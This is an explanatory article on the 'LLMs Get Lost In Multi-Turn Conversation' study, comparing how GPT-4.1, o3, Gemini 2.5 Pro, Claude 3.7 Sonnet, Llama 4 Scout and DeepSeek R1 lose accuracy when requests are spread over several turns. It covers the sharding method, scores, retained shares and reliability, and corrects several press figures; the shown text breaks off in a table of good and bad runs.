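# How GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 compared in multi-turn conversations

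## The study, the models and the test

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text piece by piece. People use them in conversation. For example, someone might ask for a Python function, read the reply, and then add a condition they forgot to mention. Researchers, however, have mostly tested the models by putting a complete request into one message and scoring the one reply.

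In May 2025, Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research and Hiroaki Hayashi and Yingbo Zhou of Salesforce Research published *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took about 600 requests from existing tests and gave each one to 15 models both whole and in pieces spread over a conversation. Every model did worse in conversation, and the average drop was 39 percent.

The experiment consisted of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which another language model played the user. The oldest model tested, Claude 3 Haiku, dates from March 2024 and the newest from spring 2025. Most of their makers have since released successors.

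A request that arrives in pieces is *underspecified* until the last piece arrives, meaning that it lacks information the model needs for a correct answer. Tests with several turns existed before 2025 (a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it), but in most of them each turn set a separate small task that could be graded on its own. Laban and colleagues call such conversations episodic. They argue that episodic tests make models look better than they are, because the model never has to combine facts from several messages into one answer. Those tests also used different tasks from the single-message tests, so the two sets of scores couldn't be compared directly. Giving models the same requests both in a single message and over several turns makes that comparison possible.

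### Publication and press coverage

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper for 2026. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), has the same table of scores as the preprint. On 23 April 2026, ICLR named it one of two Outstanding Papers, from a longlist of 36. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page, which presents the code for the test, lists the Outstanding Paper prize as a "Best Paper Award".

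The award committee discussed concerns about "dated models" but decided that the method and the conclusions still applied to current ones, according to *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026). That was an expert judgement, and the announcement contains no new measurements. By then, though, Laban's team had rerun the test on newer models and still found a large loss, as The Decoder reported at the end of February 2026 in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

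The general press had begun covering the study that same month, nine months after the preprint. Windows Central's *Even Microsoft says that AI chatbots get dumber the longer you talk* named six of the 15 models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 4, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other outlets repeated the story. 112.ua's *Why AI Chatbots Struggle in Long Conversations* listed the same six, while RBC-Ukraine's *AI chatbots get dumber?*, dated 23 February 2026, replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-4, a different and older model.

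These articles contain some mistakes. The Windows Central headline says reliability fell by 112 percent, which is impossible because a score on a scale from 0 to 100 can't fall by more than 100 percent. The 112 percent figure is the rise in unreliability, the gap between a model's good and bad runs of the same request. The article also says researchers "analyzed 200,000+ AI conversations" without mentioning that a program played the user, so readers could easily think the researchers studied real people's chat logs.

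The conversations in the test were short, so "the longer you talk" describes them poorly. A typical request came in three to five pieces, and for five of the six tasks the whole exchange typically fit within 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is short for a 2025 model. Laban and colleagues state that they meant to study conversations of ordinary length, not to stress-test long contexts. The trade press had done somewhat better when the study was new. The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds* explained how the researchers built the conversations, though its title also emphasizes length.

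### The models

Companies often change a model without renaming it, so the exact version matters when comparing these results with others. Laban and colleagues list the following for the six models named in the press.

| Model | Maker | Version | Access through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | OpenAI / Microsoft |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | Google |
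| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 | Amazon Bedrock |
| o3 | OpenAI | o3-2025-04-16 | OpenAI / Microsoft |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | none given | Amazon Bedrock |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E | Together AI |

The Gemini model was a preview from March 2025, so its scores may not match those of the version Google later released under the same name. Llama 4 is a family of models, though newspapers used the name for the one member the researchers tested, Scout. The results are not evidence about the others.

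The other nine were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, OLMo 2 13B from the research institute AI2, Phi-4 from Microsoft and Command A from Cohere.

The researchers count o3 and DeepSeek R1 as reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate thinking before they reply. Thinking takes up tokens, so these two had a limit of 10,000 tokens per reply, while the others had 1,000. All 15 models ran at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and at 1.0 a model that receives the same message twice will usually write two different replies, so the researchers ran every request ten times.

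### Cutting a request into shards

In one word problem from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics questions, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and Jay needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues cut this problem into five pieces, which they call shards. Each shard carries a single item of information:

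1. the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for the fight
2. that the fight is with his sister
3. that he makes 20 snowballs an hour
4. that he needs 60
5. that 2 melt every 15 minutes

The second shard doesn't affect the arithmetic, but the fifth changes the answer. Without it, 60 snowballs at 20 an hour take three hours, so a model that responds before it receives the fifth shard will probably answer three hours, having reasoned correctly from the information it had.

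The conference version formally defines a good set of shards. A request *q* consists of a main intent *I* and the clarifications *c*₁, …, *c*ₘ that a solver needs to get the intended answer. A set of shards *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ is valid for *q* if together they carry the same intent and clarifications. The first shard, *s*₁, must state the intent, so that the model knows from the start what kind of thing the user wants. The remaining shards must make sense in any order. The researchers also split each request as finely as they could and changed its wording as little as possible.

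A language model drafted the shards and people finished them. The model first marked the segments of the original text that each carry one piece of information, and the researchers dropped any request with fewer than three segments. The model then chose the segment with the overall goal as the opening shard and rewrote the others as things a person might say in a chat, each understandable on its own. In the snowball problem, the question comes near the end of the original text and became the opening shard.

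Next came an automatic check for lost information. The researchers ran each request ten times in its original wording, ten times as a list of all its shards, and ten times as a list with every shard after the first in shuffled order. They kept the request only if the average score on each kind of list was at least 80 percent of the score on the original:

P(list) ≥ 0.8 × P(original) and P(shuffled list) ≥ 0.8 × P(original)

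Finally, two of the authors read every set of shards used in the experiment and corrected or rejected what did not work. Some corrections were small. For example, the draft simply stated that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, but in the final version the user introduces this as "the problem". Laban and colleagues estimate that the manual work took about three hours per 100 requests.

The study kept only 45 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, one of its two sources of programming problems, because the rest were too simple to yield enough shards. The results are therefore about requests with several conditions. A request with one condition can't be spread over a conversation, but leaving such requests out means the scores don't estimate how well models do on the average request people type.

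### FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED

The main experiment tested each model on each request under three conditions. In FULL, the model gets the original text in one message. In SHARDED, it gets the shards over a conversation, at most one per turn. In CONCAT, it gets all the shards as a bulleted list in a single message, with an instruction to take every point into account.

CONCAT is a control. A model might do badly in SHARDED simply because the cutting and rewording lost information or made the request hard to read, but then it would do badly in CONCAT too. If it does well in both FULL and CONCAT and badly only in SHARDED, the wording of the shards is unlikely to be the cause, which leaves the piecemeal delivery.

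CONCAT is a good control, with two qualifications. First, the 80 percent filter was designed to remove requests on which the bulleted list did much worse than the original. Similar CONCAT and FULL scores are therefore partly a product of selection, and less impressive than they would be on unfiltered requests. Second, the program playing the user in SHARDED rewords each shard again during the conversation, and CONCAT can't show whether anything is lost in that step, so the researchers read conversations to check.

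About 600 requests, 15 models, three conditions and ten runs multiply to roughly 270,000, which fits with the figure of "more than 200,000". Only about a third of these were multi-turn conversations, because FULL and CONCAT consist of one message and one reply each.

### How a SHARDED conversation runs

In four of the six tasks, GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, plays the user. This simulated user sees all the shards and the conversation so far. It always opens with the first shard. After that, it picks the remaining shard that best fits what the model under test has just written, and rewords it to suit. For example, if the model asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the simulated user should bring up the 60.

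The researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to play a user who is "inherently lazy" and in a hurry. The simulated user should keep its messages short, may make typing errors, and should never ask questions. It may reveal at most one shard at a time, must reveal all of that shard, and may not use the same shard twice. If no shard covers what the model asks about, the simulated user gives an unhelpful reply such as "I don't know" and reveals nothing.

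Before the first turn, the model under test receives only the information it needs for the task, such as the structure of the database it has to query. It isn't told that the request will be incomplete or that more messages will follow, and it isn't encouraged to ask questions. Laban and colleagues concede that such a warning would probably change how models behave. They left it out because in practice nobody knows beforehand that a conversation will go this way, and they wanted to see the default behaviour.

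GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven classes, adapted from an earlier scheme by Christine Herlihy and colleagues. The most important class is the *answer attempt*, a reply with a complete proposed solution. A clarification is a short reply with one specific question, and an interrogation is a reply with several. In a discussion, the model talks about the problem without solving it. When hedging, it offers different answers for different cases. The last two classes are refusals and empty replies.

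Only answer attempts are scored. GPT-4o-mini extracts the answer itself, such as a number or a block of code, so that the surrounding text does not affect the score, and a task-specific program then marks it. A reply that Jay needs three hours if no snowballs melt, and longer if some do, would count as hedging. It would receive no credit but also no penalty, and the conversation would continue.

In a conversation about the snowball problem, the simulated user might start by asking how long until Jay is ready for the fight. The model asks how many snowballs he needs, which is a clarification, and the user says 60. The model then asks how fast Jay works, and the user says he makes 20 an hour. The model answers three hours. The grader marks this answer attempt wrong, and the user mentions the melting. If the model then corrects its answer to five hours, it has solved the problem.

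A conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer, or when a new turn is due and the simulated user has no shards left. A model that responds to the last shard with a question therefore gets no further chance to answer, and only its earlier attempts, if any, can count.

### The best attempt counts

A model can make several answer attempts in one SHARDED conversation, and the researchers had to decide which of them to count. They took the best one. If the attempts in a conversation score *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ, the score of the conversation is

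S = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

A model's *average performance* on a request is the mean of S over the ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

This rule favours SHARDED. In FULL and CONCAT the model replies once and so has at most one attempt, whereas a conversation with five shards allows up to five. A model can also get full marks for an early guess made without all the shards. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model trained on the snowball problem might answer "five hours" on the first turn, before it has been given any numbers. Laban and colleagues mention memorised questions, lucky inference about the missing shards and lenient grading as possible causes.

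A real user does not know which of five answers is correct and will probably go with the last, but the SHARDED results count the best attempt. Scoring only the last attempt could not have raised those results, since the last can't beat the best. The scoring rule therefore doesn't explain the drop and, if anything, hides part of it.

### The six tasks

All the requests come from public benchmarks, and Laban and colleagues kept the scoring method of each.

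| Task | The model has to produce | Source | Requests | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | a Python function | HumanEval, LiveCodeBench | 100 | right or wrong |
| Database | a database query in SQL | Spider | 107 | right or wrong |
| Actions | commands to other software | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 105 | right or wrong |
| Math | a number | GSM8K | 103 | right or wrong |
| Data-to-Text | a caption for a table | ToTTo | 120 | 0 to 100 |
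| Summary | a summary with citations | Summary of a Haystack | 92 | 0 to 100 |

In Code, the grader runs the function on a set of test cases, with a time limit. Some of the problems come from HumanEval, and the rest are easy and medium ones from LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of algorithmic puzzles.

In the Database task, the model translates an English request into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One request is for the names of all stores that stock more products than the average store. When this request is split into shards, the user first asks for "large stores" and only later explains what large means. The grader runs the model's query and a reference query on several databases, and the results must match on all of them. The researchers again left out problems that the benchmark's makers rated easy, because those seldom yielded three shards.

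For Actions, the model receives a list of software functions and has to write the calls that do what the user wants. In one example, the user wants a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 of Maroon 5. In the SHARDED version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then names the two artists one at a time, and gives the split last. The benchmark's official software compares the calls with a reference answer. For Math, as in the snowball problem, the model has to give the correct number.

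Since these four tasks are all or nothing, each run scores 0 or 100, and a model's average performance on a request is the percentage of runs it got right. The other two tasks are scored on a sliding scale. Their conversations use shards in a form that the researchers fixed beforehand, instead of a language model playing the user, and every reply counts as an answer attempt.

In Data-to-Text, the model first gets a Wikipedia table and must write a one-sentence caption. Later turns add the cells the caption should describe, the page and section the table comes from, and ten example captions. Each time, the model is instructed to revise its caption using all the information so far. The score is BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts written by people. A good caption in different words can score poorly, so a score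 of 50 on this task does not mean that half the captions were wrong.

Summary is the longest task, with up to 20,000 tokens of text. The model has to summarise 20 documents with a focus on a particular question, in at most 300 words, using bullet points with a citation for each. In SHARDED, the model receives the documents two at a time over ten turns. A language model then judges how many of the relevant insights the summary covers and whether the citations are correct. Longer summaries tend to score higher on this measure, and models in conversation often exceeded the limit, so the researchers trimmed long summaries to 300 words before scoring. Phi-4 and OLMo 2 did not do this task because they could not process that much text, but all six models in this comparison did.

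The six tasks use such different scales that a mean over all of them is somewhat hard to interpret. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because the request and the scoring method stay the same within each task.

### How often the simulation went wrong

GPT-4o-mini plays the user, sorts the replies and extracts the answers, and it can make mistakes in each of these tasks. If it did so often enough, its mistakes would be counted as failures of the models under test. For example, if the simulated user forgot to mention the melting snowballs, every model would appear to be bad at arithmetic.

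Laban and colleagues read through a sample of SHARDED conversations by hand. They give the sample size as several hundred in the main text, but as 200 in the appendix and 100 in the caption of the table with the results. The sample covered Code, Database, Actions and Math, the four tasks with a simulated user.

The simulated user revealed exactly one whole shard, as intended, about 96 percent of the time, and its message suited the conversation about 98 percent of the time. Replies were sorted correctly in 95 percent of cases and answers were copied correctly in 97 percent. Some errors had no effect, either because the simulated user corrected them a turn or two later or because the copying failed on an answer that was wrong anyway. Judged as a whole, 97.8 percent of the conversations were valid. The figure was 100 percent in Actions and Database and 96 percent in Code and Math. Fewer than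 2 percent of conversations contained errors that put the model under test at a disadvantage.

A sample of 100 is small but sufficient here, because the true error rate could be two or three times as high and still account for only a small part of a 39 percent drop. The inspection also shows that rewording the shards during the conversation rarely lost information, which CONCAT does not test. It did not cover the language model that judges the summaries, but the same judge scores FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED. Reading the conversations for errors also could not show how closely GPT-4o-mini, acting as a hurried user, resembles a real one.

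## Scores of the six models, task by task

All six models did worse in conversation on all six tasks, but the size of the drop varied widely. The table gives the average performance Laban and colleagues measured for each model, first in FULL and then in SHARDED.

| Model | Code | Database | Actions | Data-to-Text | Math | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 → 72.6 | 93.0 → 46.0 | 94.7 → 62.9 | 54.6 → 28.6 | 91.7 → 70.7 | 26.5 → 13.3 |
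| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 → 68.1 | 97.3 → 43.8 | 97.8 → 36.3 | 54.8 → 46.2 | 90.2 → 64.3 | 31.2 → 24.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 → 65.6 | 93.9 → 34.9 | 95.4 → 33.3 | 45.6 → 35.1 | 85.4 → 70.0 | 29.3 → 23.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 → 53.0 | 92.0 → 35.4 | 89.8 → 60.2 | 40.2 → 21.7 | 81.6 → 63.1 | 30.7 → 26.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.4 → 70.9 | 92.1 → 31.5 | 97.0 → 47.5 | 27.0 → 20.0 | 95.5 → 67.3 | 26.1 → 17.2 |
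| Llama 4 Scout | 73.9 → 46.4 | 92.7 → 27.1 | 98.0 → 69.9 | 35.2 → 26.1 | 96.3 → 67.0 | 13.7 → 12.3 |

Scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks are success rates. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote a working Python function in 96.6 percent of its FULL runs and in 72.6 percent of its conversations. Scores on Data-to-Text and Summary are low even in FULL because of how those tasks are graded. The highest FULL score on Summary among all 15 models is Gemini's 31.2.

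Scout has both the smallest and the largest of the 36 drops: 1.4 points on Summary and 65.6 points on Database.

All six models scored lower in conversation on every task. Laban and colleagues write that this was true of all 15 models they tested, but it would be safer to say that no model clearly improved on any task. Two of the 15 did not do Summary, which leaves 88 pairs of scores, and the score fell in 87 of them. The exception is Command A on Data-to-Text, which went from 27.7 to 27.9. That rise is too small to count as an improvement, and Command A scored 33.2 on the same task in CONCAT, so by that comparison it did worse in conversation. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 also barely changed on Data-to-Text, going from 13.7 to 13.3 and from 23.9 to 23.2.

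### Differences between the tasks

Because the tasks use different scales, the drops are easier to compare as *retained shares*, the SHARDED score as a percentage of the FULL score. The last column shows the overall figure Laban and colleagues give for each model, and the other columns are calculated from the scores above.

| Model | Code | Database | Actions | Data-to-Text | Math | Summary | Overall |
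|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.8 | 29.2 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 89.8 | 66.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.1 | 37.2 | 34.9 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9 | 45.0 | 37.1 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 79.8 | 64.5 |
| o3 | 61.3 | 38.5 | 67.0 | 54.0 | 77.3 | 86.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 | 49.5 | 66.4 | 52.4 | 77.1 | 50.2 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.3 | 34.2 | 49.0 | 74.1 | 70.5 | 65.9 | 60.8 |

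All six models lost more than half of their score on Database. It was the worst task for four of them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did even worse on Actions. Of all 15 models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash kept more than half of its Database score, falling from 96.3 to 51.3. Strict grading is part of the reason for these losses, since a query that uses the wrong definition of a "large store" scores zero even if the rest of it is good. But Code and Math are also graded all or nothing, and the six models kept between 61 and 84 percent of their scores on those tasks.

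The models differed most on Actions. In FULL, where they got the whole request at once, they all scored between 89.8 and 98.0. In SHARDED, Scout was right in 69.9 percent of conversations, GPT-4.1 in 62.9 percent and o3 in 60.2 percent, while Gemini fell to 36.3 percent and Claude to 33.3 percent. Scout was right nearly twice as often as Gemini in SHARDED, although the two were almost level in FULL.

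Overall ability doesn't explain this pattern. Command A (72.0), Llama 3.3 70B (71.0) and Scout (69.9) have the three best SHARDED scores on Actions among the 15 models, though none of them was among the strongest models in FULL. Laban and colleagues single out Command A as the model that degraded least on this task, but Llama 3.3 70B lost slightly less, falling from 95.0 to 71.0 while Command A fell from 98.5 to 72.0.

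The Actions scores can be misleading because the grader checks each reply separately. All the requests come from the Berkeley leaderboard's Parallel category, in which the model has to make several calls to satisfy one request. In the playlist example from the previous section, a correct answer contains one call for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and another for 15 minutes of Maroon 5. If a model wrote the Taylor Swift call in one turn and only the Maroon 5 call in the next, the conversation would score zero because neither reply contains both calls, even though both might have gone through in a real music app. The scores alone can't show whether Claude or Gemini did this more than the others, but part of their collapse could reflect a habit of sending only what is new.

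The researchers read some of the conversations to check the simulation, but this doesn't settle the matter either. If their sample was spread evenly across four tasks and 15 models, it included only a few of Claude's or Gemini's attempts at Actions.

On Code, Claude retained 84.1 percent of its FULL score, the largest share of the six models. It lost 12.4 points, while the other five lost between 24 and 33.4. But its FULL score of 78.0 was the second lowest, and in conversation it still scored slightly lower than GPT-4.1, R1 and Gemini, despite their larger losses.

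Gemini's result on Data-to-Text is more impressive because it started high and stayed high. Gemini and GPT-4.1 were practically tied in FULL, at 54.8 and 54.6, but in conversation Gemini scored 46.2 and GPT-4.1 only 28.6. The score measures overlap with captions that people wrote, so it could fall because a caption leaves out a fact or because it differs from the reference captions in wording and length. The score alone doesn't show which.

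On Math the six ended up close together, between 63.1 and 70.7. Some of that spread is probably chance. With about 100 requests and ten runs of each, a score near 50 has a standard error of at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points. Two models would need to be about 4.5 points apart before random variation between runs became an unlikely explanation, and most pairs on Math are closer than that. The gaps on Actions are many times larger. This estimate covers only the luck of the runs. A different set of 100 requests would move the scores further.

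Of the six models, GPT-4.1 lost the most on the Summary task. Its score halved, from 26.5 to 13.3, while o3 kept 86 percent of its score and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 80 percent. Some models outside this group did far worse. Command A fell from 24.3 to 4.9 and Claude 3 Haiku from 11.6 to 1.6, and those low scores are the best of ten attempts.

### Which model did best

Llama 4 Scout has the highest overall retained share of all 15 models, but its mean SHARDED score over the six tasks is the lowest of the six models compared here. Its high retained share is therefore not evidence that it was the best model to have a conversation with.

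The two rankings differ because of how Laban and colleagues calculate the overall figure. They work out the retained share for each task separately and then take the average:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆) / 6, where each r is SHARDED / FULL × 100 for one task.

For Scout this is

(62.8 + 29.2 + 71.3 + 74.1 + 69.6 + 89.8) / 6 = 66.1.

The average gives every task the same weight, however high or low its scores are, so keeping most of a low score can offset losing most of a high one. Scout keeps 29.2 percent of its score on Database, where it falls from 92.7 to 27.1, and 89.8 percent on Summary, where it falls from 13.7 to 12.3. Those two shares average 59.5 percent. But if we add up the scores first, Scout falls from 106.4 to 39.4 and keeps only 37 percent.

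This also makes Scout's first place fragile. An extra point on Summary raises Scout's overall share by 1.2 points, while an extra point on Database raises it by less than 0.2. If Scout had scored 11.3 on Summary instead of 12.3, Claude would have been first.

The table shows the overall shares and three other measures, all calculated from the same scores. "Without Summary" is the average of the other five retained shares, and the last column is a model's mean SHARDED score divided by its mean FULL score.

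| Model | Mean FULL | Mean SHARDED | Overall retained share | Without Summary | Mean SHARDED / mean FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 61.8 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 47.3 | 64.5 | 61.5 | 60.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3 | 43.8 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| o3 | 70.1 | 43.3 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.9 | 42.4 | 60.8 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.3 | 41.5 | 66.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

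GPT-4.1 is fifth by the overall retained share and first by everything else that concerns conversation. Its mean SHARDED score is

(72.6 + 46.0 + 62.9 + 28.6 + 70.7 + 13.3) / 6 = 49.0,

and Scout's is

(46.4 + 27.1 + 69.9 + 26.1 + 67.0 + 12.3) / 6 = 41.5.

GPT-4.1's overall share is low largely because it did badly on Summary. Without that task, GPT-4.1 moves from fifth to first and Scout drops from first to fourth.

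The plain mean is also flawed because it mixes different scales. On the four right-or-wrong tasks alone, GPT-4.1 averages 63.1 in SHARDED, R1 is second at 54.3, and Claude is last at 51.0. GPT-4.1 therefore has a clear lead on these tasks, but the order of the other five models depends heavily on which scores one averages.

The SHARDED scores, ideally those for the relevant task, are the best guide to which model gives the best answers in a conversation. Retained shares are better for judging how much a model's result depends on the way the user delivers the request, but shares of 66.1, 65.9, 64.5 and 64.1 are too close to rank. Averages also hide the variation between runs of the same request, which grew sharply in conversation.

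Laban and colleagues observe that the stronger models lost about as much as the weaker ones, and suggest that this is partly because a model with low FULL scores has fewer points to lose. This explanation holds for losses measured in points, but less obviously for losses measured as a share of the starting score. A model that starts at 13.7 can still lose all of it, and Claude 3 Haiku lost 86 percent of an even lower Summary score. When the starting score is low, a difference of a point or two can also change the share greatly.

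### How much the rewording mattered

Getting all the shards in one message made almost no difference for most of the six models. In CONCAT, R1 reached 103.6 percent of its FULL score, Claude 100.4, Gemini 100.1, o3 98.1 and GPT-4.1 97.9. Scout was the exception at 91.0.

The following table gives the mean scores of the six models under all three conditions.

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
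| Code | 88.6 | 84.2 | 62.8 |
| Database | 93.5 | 86.3 | 36.5 |
| Actions | 95.5 | 96.6 | 51.7 |
| Data-to-Text | 42.9 | 44.8 | 29.6 |
| Math | 90.1 | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Summary | 26.3 | 26.0 | 19.6 |

Actions is the clearest case, because rewording the request can't explain the drop there. The models did slightly better with the bulleted list than with the original request, then lost 45 points when the same items arrived one at a time. On Database, rewording accounted for about 7 points of the 57-point drop.

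Laban and colleagues report that the 15 models' CONCAT scores averaged 95.1 percent of their FULL scores. (Their figures for the individual models average 95.8 percent, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) They conclude that lost information doesn't explain the drop in SHARDED, and this is convincing for the overall result. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Claude 3 Haiku kept between 86 and 92 percent of their FULL scores, which the researchers take as a sign that small models cope less well with harmless changes of wording. Scout, which they don't list among the small models, falls in the same range.

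The conclusion doesn't hold equally well for every model and task. On Code, Scout scored 73.9 in FULL, 60.3 in CONCAT and 46.4 in SHARDED, so about half of its drop was already present in CONCAT, without a multi-turn conversation. On Data-to-Text, its scores were 35.2, 28.2 and 26.1, so more than three quarters of the loss came from presenting the request as a bulleted list. Llama 3.3 70B is the most extreme example. It scored 72.0 on Code in FULL, 52.7 in CONCAT and 51.6 in SHARDED, so once the request was in pieces, spreading them over a conversation made almost no difference. For GPT-4.1, a third of the 24-point drop on Code was already present in CONCAT.

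For Code, the reason may be mundane. A FULL request from HumanEval includes the first line of the function as code, which gives the function's name and inputs. Laban and colleagues mention similar starter code in both FULL and CONCAT for LiveCodeBench problems, but only in FULL for HumanEval. If the bulleted CONCAT requests for HumanEval left out that line, some models may have written sound functions that didn't fit the tests.

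On Data-to-Text, by contrast, R1 and Claude scored higher in CONCAT than in FULL. R1 rose from 27.0 to 36.7 and Claude from 45.6 to 53.3. This task alone lifts R1's overall CONCAT figure above 100 percent, to 103.6; its average on the other five tasks is 97 percent. One possible explanation is that the last shard contains ten sample captions, which would help a model match the expected style, whereas the researchers' description of the original requests lists only the table, the highlighted cells and the names of the page and section. But seven of the 15 models did worse in CONCAT than in FULL on this task, so the samples can't fully explain the differences. Whatever the cause, FULL may be too low a baseline for R1 here. In conversation, R1 kept 74.1 percent of its FULL score on Data-to-Text but 54.5 percent of its CONCAT score.

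Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, later used the same three conditions for a different kind of task. They split up 750 questions that require combining several facts and gave them to ten models, none of them among the six here. When the models had to answer from memory, the largest model of each family kept 94.3 percent of its FULL score in CONCAT, close to the result of Laban's team. The average score for all ten models fell by 17 percent from FULL to SHARDED.

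Handa and Azad also tested systems that search a collection of documents before they answer, as many commercial assistants do. The wording of the question mattered more in these systems. For some search methods, much of the loss appeared even when the question was rewritten as a list of clues in a single message, because the search used the user's words directly and returned worse documents. The effect was strongest for methods that match the text of the query or a numerical representation of it. None of the six tasks in the original study involved a search, so its reassuring CONCAT scores are weak evidence about products with built-in search.

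### Where 39, 35 and 28 percent come from

The headline figure of 39 percent is the average loss across all 15 models, whose overall retained shares average 61.0 percent. The six models in this comparison did a little better, with an average retained share of 63.9 percent and a loss of 36 percent. The other nine lost an average of 41 percent.

In their May 2025 preprint, Laban and colleagues gave the loss as 39 percent in the abstract but 35 percent in the caption of the first figure. The conference version has 39 percent in both places. The scores are the same in both versions, so the 35 was most likely a mistake or a leftover from an earlier draft.

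The average loss of the 15 models also depends on the baseline. It is 39 percent against FULL and 36.5 percent against CONCAT. The Decoder reported a loss of 33 percent in the re-test of newer models and described the comparison as one between SHARDED and CONCAT. If that description is right, the loss has fallen by about 3.5 percentage points since the original study, not 6.

The other widely quoted figure is a fall from 90 to 65 percent. It comes from the introduction of the paper, where Laban and colleagues call it a drop of 25 points. In relative terms it is

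(90 − 65) / 90 = 27.8 percent,

well short of 39. The two figures therefore can't be two ways of describing the same average, and the paper does not say which models or tasks the 90 and the 65 refer to.

The printed scores don't match a drop from 90 to 65. No model averaged 90 in FULL over the six tasks; the highest mean is Gemini's 78.1. Without Data-to-Text and Summary, where all models score low, the average falls from 84 to 49 for all 15 models and from 92 to 54 for the six best-known ones, which suggests that 90 to 65 understates the drop. Math comes closest to those two figures, with a fall from 90 to 67 for the six.

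Windows Central nevertheless attributed these numbers to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and RBC-Ukraine repeated them for chatbots in general. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-4.1 fell from 94 to 63, which is close to those numbers, but Gemini fell from 96 to 53. The Decoder's article on the original study reported that accuracy dropped from about 90 percent to 51. It appears to have subtracted 39 points from 90, but the 39 percent was a relative loss, which would leave 55.

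## Best and worst runs of the same model

A model that scores 60 percent might solve the same six requests out of ten every time and always fail the other four, or it might solve each of the ten in about six runs out of ten. Starting over after a failure helps only in the second case. Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times under each condition partly to tell these cases apart.

### Aptitude and unreliability

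If S is the set of scores from the ten runs of one request, then

A = percentile₉₀(S)

U = percentile₉₀(S) − percentile₁₀(S)

A is the model's *aptitude* on that request, the score it reaches in its good runs. U is its *unreliability*, the gap between its good and bad runs. The researchers calculate both for each request, then average them over all requests. A SHARDED run gets the score of its best answer attempt, so a bad run is one where no attempt scored well.

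Laban and colleagues illustrate the two measures with a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten requests ten times. In FULL, it always solves nine requests and never solves the tenth. In conversation, its average falls from 90 to 60, which can happen in several ways.

| Case | Results on the ten requests | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 9 always right, 1 always wrong | 90 | 90 | 0 |
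| Lost aptitude | 6 always right, 4 always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Lost reliability | 3 right in 6 runs of 10, 6 right in 7 runs of 10, 1 always wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Both | 3 always right, 5 right in 6 runs of 10, 2 always wrong | 60 | 80 | 50 |

In the "lost reliability" case, nine of the ten requests have mixed results. Each has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, so its unreliability is 100, and the average unreliability over the ten requests is 90. The model can still solve every request it solved in FULL, but no longer in every run.

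The paper gives the unreliability in the "both" case as 60. By its own definition the figure should be 50, because five of the ten requests have mixed results:

(5 × 100 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 50

The error is only in the illustration. Laban and colleagues write that the real models most resembled this case, losing a little aptitude and a lot of reliability.

### Good and bad runs of the six models

The table gives the measured values in FULL and then in SHARDED. "Bad runs" are the 10th-percentile scores. Some gaps are off by a point because of rounding.

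| Model | Good runs (aptitude) | Bad runs | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82 → 71 | 68 → 24 | 14 → 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 → 71 | 70 → 20 | 13 → 50 |
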